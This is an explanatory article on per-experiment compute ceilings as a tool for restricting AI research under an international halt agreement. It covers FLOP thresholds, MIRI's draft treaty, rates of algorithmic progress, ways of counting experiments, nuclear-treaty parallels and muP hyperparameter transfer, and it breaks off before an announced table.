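# Compute Ceilings on Individual AI Experiments as a Way to Restrict Research

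## What is a compute ceiling on experiments, and why is one proposed?

A compute ceiling on experiments is a rule that forbids any single artificial intelligence (AI) experiment from using more than a set amount of computation, whatever the experiment studies. The idea comes up in discussions of international agreements to slow or halt the development of more capable AI. Such an agreement has to limit the training of very large models, and researchers who have drafted one in detail conclude that it must also restrict some research. A ceiling uses a numerical limit to decide which research to restrict, so no one has to judge ideas, as they would under a rule based on subject matter.

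### Compute, FLOP and frontier scale

Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training run adjusts these numbers step by step until the model performs well on a large body of data, and the run's compute is the total number of operations it uses. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

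FLOP measure the total number of operations performed, while hardware speed is measured in operations per second. Speed is usually compared with that of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second when it stores each number in 16 bits. Any mix of chips with the combined speed of 16 H100s counts as 16 H100-equivalents. Some experiments need a lot of hardware but few operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of testing new ways to split a model across many chips, which doesn't require training a whole model.

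Frontier scale means the compute of the largest training runs of the day. Companies often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Barnett's paper, from July 2025, implies 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the frontier models of that year, and the largest runs have probably grown since. For models a little behind the frontier, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt) cites lower figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Existing legal thresholds are at or above these levels. A commenter on the MIRI post notes that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model.

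Barnett and the drafters of the agreement described below all work at MIRI, so much of the detailed thinking about compute limits on research comes from one team with a settled view of the danger.

### Why a limit on large runs leads to a limit on research

More compute and better methods both make models more capable. Algorithmic progress means improvements in model design, training procedure or data handling that let a smaller training run reach a capability that used to need a larger one. Models can still improve this way under a law that caps training runs.

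Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability had fallen about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. If an agreement banned every run above 10^24 FLOP and methods kept improving at that pace, a run at the limit would achieve after one year what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the agreement was signed. After a little over four years, it would match a run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper end of frontier scale in 2025. Developers could therefore exceed the level of capability that the ban was meant to hold without breaking it.

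The same arithmetic applies to the hardware that inspectors must watch. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use it to begin their defence of research restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. If an owner may run at most 16 chips without inspection in the first year, threefold annual progress would let one chip do the same work after about two and a half years. The authorities would then have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable in any case.

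Progress can also jump well ahead of its average rate. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, and negotiators would have had little warning of it. Scher and colleagues also raise a more speculative danger, that an approach other than neural networks might succeed with far less compute. A later paper from the same institute, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

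The argument gives stronger support for the direction of change than for its speed, because all the measured rates come from years when thousands of people worked on better methods with growing budgets. A halt would change both conditions.

### How fast methods improve

Later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than threefold and differ from one another by a factor of ten, partly because of noise and partly because the studies measure different things.

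The 2024 estimate covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. It left out post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Much recent progress has come from post-training.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability score falls about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one score, C, and assumed that C = k·log F + b. Here F is training compute, k measures how much the score rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b represents the quality of the methods. When b rises, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(rise in b ÷ k). Estimating k required models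 of different sizes made by the same recipe, and only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives a factor of about six.

The weak point is k, because estimates of it vary widely. Llama and Llama 2, taken separately, give rates of five and four, while Llama 3.1 gives 20 for unknown reasons. The paper's full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Its comparison of total progress with progress at fixed compute is still useful. The best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year in total, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of that with compute held fixed. On these numbers, more than half of the progress would still have happened if the size of training runs had been frozen.

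The highest figures come from a researcher at MIRI who measured how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each level of a widely used index of test scores, he fitted a trend line to the models that had each reached that level with the least compute so far. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

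Catch-up is fast for reasons unrelated to new discoveries. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. The catch-up figures include its benefits, while Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their sample. Followers also know that the goal is reachable. Newer models may be tuned to the tests, and some reach high scores by computing longer when they answer, which is not included in the count of training compute. A single model can also shift the results, because the method always uses the model with the least training compute at each level. The researcher's best guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. Barnett reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60.

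| What the estimate measures | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time until a 10^24 FLOP run matches a 10^26 FLOP run of the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Leading models, capability score | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Catch-up, median | 16 times | 1.7 years |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 years |

The last column extends each rate at a constant pace. The catch-up rows are probably the better guide for the first months of a halt, since large models would already exist and smaller ones could learn from them. The slower rows apply beyond the level of the best existing model, where there is no better model to learn from. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate may depend on size, and could for example be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check. This matters because a ceiling would keep researchers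 at small sizes.

### Restricting research by content or by compute

A content rule restricts research by its subject, method or aim. It might forbid work intended to make general-purpose models cheaper to train. Such a rule targets the danger directly but can be hard to apply. For example, a hospital team improving a network for reading X-rays may find a training procedure that works equally well for language models, and an official then has to decide whether and when the project broke the rule. Officials would need expert knowledge and access to unpublished ideas to make these decisions, and two governments that distrust each other could interpret the same rule differently.

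A per-experiment ceiling avoids most of this. A researcher can estimate the operations an experiment will use before starting it, and an inspector can check the estimate afterwards without judging the idea being tested. The limit is the same for a company, a university and a foreign rival. Arms control negotiators have often preferred numerical limits for this reason. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and note that numerical caps prevent disputes over what qualitative language means. A ceiling would also leave experiments that use little compute unrestricted, so it would not affect most AI researchers.

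One objection to a ceiling is that researchers often develop ideas on small models and then apply them to the largest ones. If small experiments are enough to find the improvements in the table above, a ceiling would stop very little research, even if operations were counted accurately.

No published proposal appears to use a per-experiment ceiling as its only definition of restricted research. The closest is Barnett (2025), which examines possible caps on the total operations a researcher or company may use in a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, and on the hardware they may own. The first cap limits total research compute, not the compute used in each experiment. Barnett judged that the caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and thought they would need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*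 (Scher, 2026) catalogues ways to check compliance with a research ban and deliberately leaves open what the ban should cover.

### The numbers in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed compute limits are in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

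The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance notice and written approval from inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs have no oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and the public could download many of them. According to the draft, there is no way to prevent their use, but a treaty could stop anyone from improving them on a large scale. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, whether the chips sit in one building or work together over fast connections.

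MIRI's team says it would rather limit what models can do than how much compute they use. But compute is known in advance, while nobody can tell what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute, don't solve this problem. They estimate how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which is hard to translate into dangerous abilities, and they hold only while methods and data stay the same.

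The 10^24 FLOP threshold is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), a model close to the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI expected models at that level to be harmless with the methods of the day, and wanted a margin for progress during the one to two years it imagined would pass before an agreement took effect. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, and MIRI describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little. The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors could also see whether illicit research was improving mid-sized models.

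The limit is 16 chips because few individuals own that many, as sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 probably can't be detected reliably. One commenter on its post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to build superintelligence, and concluded that a plan should not depend on policing runs that small.

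An experiment that trains a model is a training run, so the draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP already applies to such experiments. The drafters did not consider this limit sufficient, and a separate article also restricts research by content.

### Three example ceilings

The following sections test the idea at three levels, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The two higher levels are the draft's thresholds, applied to research. The lowest is roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and close to the amount in Barnett's example of a monthly allowance. The table shows how long an experiment at each level would take on hardware of different sizes, and includes 10^20 for comparison. The times are based on the draft's definition of an H100, 990 trillion operations a second, and on chips that never idle.

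| Compute of the experiment | One H100 | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 28 hours | 1¾ hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10^21 FLOP | 12 days | 18 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 months | 7 days | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 years | 2 years | 12 days |

Real runs lose time, often half of it, to communication between chips and other overheads. Storing numbers in 8 bits can offset some of this loss because it doubles the speed of an H100. Scher and colleagues assume both effects, which cancel out, so their figures of 7.3 days and two years for 16 chips agree with the table.

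The three levels are far apart in practice. A graduate student could reach the lowest ceiling, 10^21 FLOP, by renting a single chip for under two weeks. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate and needs a data centre to finish within weeks. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times as much compute as that, and 100,000 times as much as an experiment at the lowest ceiling.

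## What counts as one experiment?

A per-experiment ceiling has to define what counts as one experiment, because researchers seldom settle a question with a single training run. They usually run a sweep, in which they train the same small model many times and vary one or more hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 combinations of settings and spends 10^21 FLOP on each, under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP. If each run counts as an experiment, the laboratory complies, because every run uses a tenth of the limit. If the whole sweep counts as one experiment, it uses 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit and as much as the largest training run that MIRI's draft agreement permits. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish the sweep in 12 days by giving each run its own chip.

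MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* includes the remaining ambiguities about counting in its list of the limitations of any FLOP threshold.

### Four possible units

The simplest unit is a single run, from the first change to a model's parameters to the last. An inspector can estimate its compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual rule of thumb for training a language model is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a billion parameters uses about 10^21 FLOP on 170 billion tokens. The inspector doesn't need to know why the researcher started the run. But this unit allows the whole sweep, and would allow a sweep of a million runs, because each run is counted separately.

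A definition based on training also misses some experiments. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. A researcher testing a new way to search through thousands of a finished model's answers changes no parameters, so the experiment could use any amount of compute without counting as a training run. A ceiling on experiments would also have to cover running finished models.

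If a rule added up all the runs that test one hypothesis, the sweep would count as 10^24 FLOP and exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues go partway towards this by including large-scale hyperparameter searches in their definition of a training run, but they don't give a figure for "large-scale". Researchers word their own hypotheses, however, so the laboratory could present its sweep either as one question about the best settings or as a hundred narrower questions of ten runs each, and each of the hundred would just fit under the ceiling. To reject the second description, an official would have to judge which ideas belong together, and this kind of judgement makes content rules hard to apply.

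A project's total is harder to disguise, because a project usually has a budget, a team and a start date. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend a similar measure for laws that apply above a compute threshold. Developers would count all the compute they use on the way to a finished system, including work that turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers concede that basic research is a grey area, since a company may use one technique in several later models, and they rely on itemised reports to make developers' accounting choices visible. A limit on research would fall almost entirely within this grey area, because most experiments never lead to a finished system.

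A project's total also grows with time. A doctoral student who trains forty small models over four years, at 5 × 10^20 FLOP each, reaches 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is twice the middle ceiling, though a single H100 could do each run in six days.

Limiting an organisation's total compute over a period avoids the question of which runs belong together, since inspectors only have to add up the use of its chips. The period should be a rolling one, such as the 30 days before any given date. With calendar months, a company could use December's allowance on the last day of the year and January's on the next. A limit on total research compute is a different policy from a ceiling on each experiment. Some proposals go further and direct how a company uses all of its compute. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions a rule requiring companies to use all of it to run existing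 models. Organisation-wide totals are most restrictive for institutions with many independent researchers. A university where 300 people each keep one H100 busy uses about 8 × 10^23 FLOP a month, nearly as much as the sweep, even if nobody there runs anything large.

| Unit | FLOP counted for the sweep | Easiest way around the limit | Harmless work that the limit could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10^21 | Divide the work into more runs | A single long run on a harmless subject |
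| All runs for one hypothesis | 10^24 | Describe the sweep as 100 questions | Studies that repeat runs for reliability |
| A project | 10^24 or more | Open a new project | Small projects that last for years |
| An organisation in a period | 10^24 plus all its other work | Set up more organisations | Universities with many small projects |

### Grouped explosions in the nuclear test treaties

Arms control negotiators had to solve the same problem for nuclear explosions. The American-Soviet Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped each underground weapon test at 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests, beyond a general duty to keep them to a minimum. It also did not cover explosions for civil engineering projects such as digging canals, which may need rows of charges that go off almost together.

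The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 defined several explosions as a group if no more than five seconds separated each from the next and straight lines of at most 40 kilometres could connect their sites. Each explosion in a group was limited to 150 kilotons. The group's total could exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side could identify and measure every explosion in it, and it could never exceed 1,500. A 1990 protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty used the same approach for weapon tests, but with limits of a tenth of a second and two kilometres.

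The conditions cover time and distance, which instruments can measure, but not the engineers' aims. A rule for AI experiments could similarly add up the compute used by all the runs that one organisation starts within 30 days and that share most of their code and data, whatever question they address. Under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, the laboratory would need 100 such periods, or about eight years, to finish its sweep. It might shorten the wait by rewriting its code between batches, so inspectors would need an agreed measure of how similar two programs are.

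Weapons development continued below the cap. The two states carried out hundreds more tests before they stopped in the early 1990s. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission stage sets off a larger fusion stage. Designers could test the fission stage at full strength and the fusion stage with less fuel. In the 1980s the United States introduced the B83 bomb, with a yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the cap, without testing it at full yield. Its designers could check their calculations against data from large tests in earlier decades. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that develops a method on small models and uses its records of past large runs to judge how the method will behave at scale.

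The parallel with nuclear tests is imperfect because small training runs can add up to a large one. An explosion destroys the device and leaves only data, so a hundred 1.5-kiloton tests don't produce a 150-kiloton weapon, whereas a training run leaves a model that the next run can continue training. Training runs are also harder to verify, since seismographs gave each government a rough measure of the other's tests from thousands of kilometres away, and no comparable instrument detects a training run in another country.

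### Marginal and cumulative counting

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, and each copy, or checkpoint, can be the starting point for further work. Under marginal counting, an experiment's compute is only what it adds to the checkpoint it starts from. If the ceiling were 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train a model with that much compute, save it, start a new experiment from the checkpoint with another 10^22, and repeat. After 100 experiments the model would have had 10^24 FLOP of training without any experiment breaking the ceiling. Cumulative counting includes the compute used to make the checkpoint, so the second experiment would count as 2 × 10^22 FLOP and be illegal.

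Cumulative counting has a drawback when an experiment starts from a large public model. A student who adjusts DeepSeek-V3 with 10^18 FLOP, about 17 minutes of work for one H100, would have to report 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would exceed all three example ceilings. Whether researchers may experiment on today's leading public models therefore depends largely on the counting method.

A proposal posted on an AI safety forum takes cumulative counting furthest. It would count all compute in an experiment's history back to September 2021, including the compute used to train the model it starts from, that model's predecessors, and any models that generated part of the training data. For example, if run Z fine-tunes model Y (continues its training on a narrower set of data), and Y is a fine-tuned version of X, the compute behind all three counts towards Z. If an experiment starts from random numbers and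 uses only data that provably existed before September 2021, only its own compute counts, presumably because older text contains little output from large models.

This sum is easy to define but hard to calculate. Casper and colleagues note that public models and datasets often have inconsistent records of their origin. They recommend excluding the compute behind open resources that a developer gets for free, partly because anyone can use those resources without effort. They also warn that a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its own half-trained model and then treating it as free. Regulators could prevent this by counting the compute behind anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

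MIRI's draft lies between the two methods. Its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models covers only the compute used in the new run. The definitions don't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they aren't, a developer could still split the work into stages on exactly the models that are already the most capable.

### How existing laws count

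Several laws attach duties to AI models above a compute threshold, so legislators have already answered some of these questions. Because these laws regulate models, the answers concern the compute used to build a model and apply only partly to experiments.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, which doesn't bind the courts. The Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, and the Act presumes systemic risk if cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade press report, developers must count all computing that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and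 generating synthetic data.

On a plain reading, that count omits the sweep, because the 1,000 small runs help the laboratory choose settings but don't change the parameters of the large model it trains afterwards. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they place them on the market. A rule aimed at research could not copy either the count or the exclusion, because it would leave out most of what it is meant to limit.

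When a company modifies someone else's model, the European Commission counts only the compute used for the modification. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on the duties of a provider only if that compute exceeds a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, describes substitute thresholds for companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk.

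The one-third rule benefits only companies other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that anything the original provider later does to its model remains part of the same model, so the compute counts toward that model's total. A fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP on DeepSeek-V3 would therefore be added to the model's total if DeepSeek carried it out, but would usually create no new duties if another company did. Three companies could also modify the model one after another, each using 30% of the original compute. The final model would have had almost twice the original training compute, but no company would have exceeded the one-third threshold.

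The Commission presents the high limit as a way to spare most developers from regulation, and the limit doesn't closely track changes in capability. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models with far less than a third of the original compute. A research ceiling with a one-third rule would leave such work unrestricted.

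California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), along with the original run, towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had separate thresholds for new and fine-tuned models. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues report in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. MIRI's draft has the same structure, but its limits are 100 times lower for new models and 300 times lower for additions to existing models.

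### What goes into the total

Even with an agreed unit, two honest laboratories could report different totals for the same work. One reason is the number format, since chips work faster when they store numbers in fewer bits. Pistillo and colleagues note that the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, covered both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not escape its threshold by switching to whole numbers. Under MIRI's draft, developers convert the operations to their 16-bit equivalent or count them in the format they used, whichever gives the higher figure. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, 10^22 operations at 32 bits count as 2 × 10^22, and 10^22 operations at 8 bits still count as 10^22.

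The forum proposal instead gives each number format a weight, ideally based on how well models perform when they differ only in format. An 8-bit multiplication counts as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 4-bit one as 0.7. With these weights, a developer who moved from 16 bits to 4 could do about 70% more multiplications under the same ceiling. That may be fair if each 4-bit multiplication contributes less to a model's performance, but negotiators would have to revise the weights as low-precision training improved.

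Failed runs are a practical problem for any strict rule. Casper and colleagues object to guidance that leaves out recomputation and abandoned branches, because a developer could train ten versions from one checkpoint and report only the compute used for the best one. But counting everything would penalise accidents. If a run planned at 8 × 10^21 FLOP fails halfway and has to restart from the beginning, the total is 1.2 × 10^22, which breaks the middle ceiling. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar difficulty, since nobody can predict the yield of a nuclear test exactly, and they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A compute ceiling could have a similar allowance, with a report for each breach.

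Repeated runs are harder to treat fairly. Training usually starts from random numbers, which are determined by a value called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed give slightly different results, so a careful researcher comparing two methods might train each of them five times. If the ten runs count as one experiment, each may use only a tenth of the ceiling. A researcher who trains each method once could use half the ceiling per run, so the rule would favor the less reliable study. But exempting all repeated runs would let a developer train hundreds of copies and keep the best one.

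Generating training data can use far more compute than training on it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so 100 billion tokens of synthetic text take around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with a billion parameters on that text takes 6 × 10^20, so a count limited to training would miss 97% of the compute. Casper and colleagues name distillation as one of the most pertinent ways narrow accounting can hide a model's cost, and they would also count the compute used to train the model that generated the text. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers used output from DeepSeek's R1 models, while the widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1. The Commission does count synthetic data, and at least one industry submission has asked it to drop that requirement. Writing training data by hand uses no FLOP, which is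 one reason Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for cost.

Casper and colleagues would also let developers leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as removing illegal images from training data. That makes sense in a law meant to encourage precautions. But in a ceiling on experiments, it would require officials to judge the aim of the work, and Casper and colleagues accept that developers may present ordinary research as safety research.

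A ceiling on each experiment is much harder to check than an organisation-wide total, because it depends on knowing where one experiment ends and the next begins. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how companies that rent out computing could support regulation, separates measuring how much compute a customer used from finding out what it was used for. A provider can estimate the amount from data it already keeps for billing, by multiplying the number of chips, the hours, their peak speed and the share of that speed they used. It needs a separate analysis to tell whether the chips were used for one large training run, several small ones or serving users. If a customer divides a job between two providers, the ceiling is harder still to check, because neither provider sees the whole job.

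Several groups may also share the work. Casper and colleagues treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so a company could not avoid the ceiling by dividing the sweep among ten partner firms under contract. They leave crowdsourced projects to future standards. If ten universities each test 100 settings and publish the results, every reader has the outcome of the full sweep, although the universities never agreed to cooperate and there is no contract to inspect. To count their work together, an authority would have to count each paper's compute toward the next paper that builds on it, and most of the field would soon exceed the ceiling.

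### Limits on operations and limits on hardware

An authority could avoid some of this accounting by limiting the chips a researcher may use. A cap on hardware limits how fast the owner can calculate, whatever the purpose, while a cap on operations limits how much calculation an experiment may do, however long it takes. *AI breakout time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, lists a maximum number of chips per owner and a maximum compute per training run as separate options, and argues that both are suboptimal.

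A hardware cap also works as a loose annual budget. Sixteen H100s running nonstop perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, enough for 50 experiments of 10^22 FLOP or for half the sweep. Dividing the work differently doesn't change that total, so the definition of an experiment no longer matters. An owner could still try to get around the cap by splitting up machines instead of runs. MIRI's draft addresses this by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. It also forbids owners to disperse chips or rotate them among sites to stay below the limit of 16.

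A ceiling on operations and a cap on hardware restrict different research. A ten-minute test of parallel training (splitting a model across many chips) on 1,000 H100s uses 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below even the lowest example ceiling, but a 16-chip limit would confine it to a monitored data centre. A three-week training run on 16 H100s complies with that limit but uses about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the middle ceiling. Better parallel training matters most to developers of very large models, so a ceiling on operations alone would barely restrict this part of frontier research. Governments that wanted to restrict that research would also need a hardware cap or a content rule.

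## Can settings tuned on a small model be used on a large one?

A sweep of 1,000 small runs, like the one in the previous section, helps a frontier developer only if the settings that work best on a small model also suit a large one. Developers can't afford to run such a sweep at full size. At MIRI's estimate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, one run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so trying 50 combinations of settings would cost about $5 billion. For years developers guessed the settings for large models from those of small ones, with mixed results. A set of scaling rules published in 2022 made these guesses far more reliable, and the small runs they require fit under all three example ceilings.

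### Why the best learning rate changes with size

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights and passes on a new list. The network's width is the length of these lists, and its depth is the number of layers. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training diverges if it is too high, meaning the numbers grow out of control and the run fails.

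In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers with the standard setup at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The rate that worked well for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one, where training sometimes failed altogether.

The reason is that the standard setup corrects for width when it sets the starting weights, but not when training changes them. The starting weights are random, so they partly cancel when a layer adds them up, and a sum of n of them grows only as the square root of n. The setup therefore gives wider layers smaller starting weights, so the sums begin at the same size whatever the width. Training moves the weights in a coordinated direction, so the changes don't cancel, and a sum of n of them grows in proportion to n.

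The effect appears even in a network with one input, one output and n units between them, with input weights u and output weights v. For an input of 1, the output is the sum of all the products u × v. In the standard setup, each u has a variance (average squared size) of 1 and each v has a variance of 1/n, so the output starts at a size of about 1. With a learning rate of 1, one step of basic gradient descent changes each v by θu and each u by θv, where θ is a number that depends on the error. This changes the output by about θ × (sum of u² + sum of v²), or roughly θ × (n + 1). If θ is 0.1, the output moves by about 26 when n is 256 and by about 819 when n is 8,192.

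Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem. If the developer divides it by n, changes to v move the output by a reasonable 0.1, but at width 8,192 changes to u move it by only 0.00001, so the input layer almost stops learning. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance in Transformers, where a rate low enough to keep the output stable leaves the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word) almost untrained.

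### Maximal update parametrization

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, gives each type of layer its own rule for how its initial variance and learning rate change with width. In the small network, it reduces the variance of v to 1/n², divides the learning rate for v by n and multiplies the rate for u by n. The sum of v² is now about 1/n. At any width, the changes to v and the changes to u then each move the output by 0.1, for a total of 0.2.

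Developers usually train language models with Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however strong the error signal is, so the scaling rules change. A hidden layer, between the input and the output, adds up n coordinated changes of that size, so its learning rate must shrink as 1/n. The output layer also adds up n values and needs the same reduction. The input layer reads from a vocabulary whose size doesn't depend on width, so its rate stays the same. The table gives the muP rules for Adam and applies them to a model that grows from width 256 to 4,096, with a learning rate of 0.0016 at the smaller width.

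| Layer | Starting variance | Learning rate | Starting variance at width 4,096 | Learning rate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Constant | Constant | Unchanged | 0.0016 |
| Hidden | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | 16 times smaller | 0.0001 |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n | 256 times smaller | 0.0001 |

The standard setup keeps the learning rate at 0.0016 in all three layers and makes the output layer's variance only 16 times smaller. An equivalent version of muP keeps the output layer's variance and learning rate constant and divides the model's final output by n instead. In Transformers, muP also changes attention, the operation that compares each token with the others. It divides the comparison scores by the number of entries in each vector being compared, instead of by the square root of that number.

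With these rules, training approaches a stable limit as the network widens. Two networks close to the limit react to a learning rate in much the same way, so their best learning rates are nearly the same. Yang and colleagues argue that muP is the only scheme of its type with this property. Most of the evidence that the best learning rate carries over between widths is experimental, but *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves a simple case. It shows that the best learning rate converges to a fixed non-zero value in networks whose layers only multiply and add.

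The developer then writes the large model in muP, tunes a small copy of it, called a proxy model, and copies the best settings to the large one. The proxy has to be large enough that its best settings would no longer change with size, but it still performs far worse than the full model. Yang and colleagues say they don't know why the best settings stop changing at a much smaller size than performance does.

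### The tests on BERT and GPT-3

The cleanest comparison in *Tensor Programs V* uses a small German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. The same compute allowed a search of either five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the full model's median score on BLEU, a standard translation metric, was 35.00 when tuned directly and 35.33 when it used settings transferred from the copy with muP. The difference was larger at the 25th percentile, 33.62 against 35.27. Copying the settings without muP made training diverge.

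They then moved to BERT, a language model for analysing text. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The whole search used about as much compute as one training run of BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. Test loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.683 for the tuned BERT-large and 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. They used the same search to tune BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. If each training example had 512 tokens, the maximum for BERT, each proxy run used about 10^18 FLOP and the whole search about 3 × 10^20.

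The largest test was on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. The researchers trained the proxy 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, and they trained the full model on 300 billion. They estimated that the search used 7% as much compute as the full run. The table converts these figures to FLOP using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

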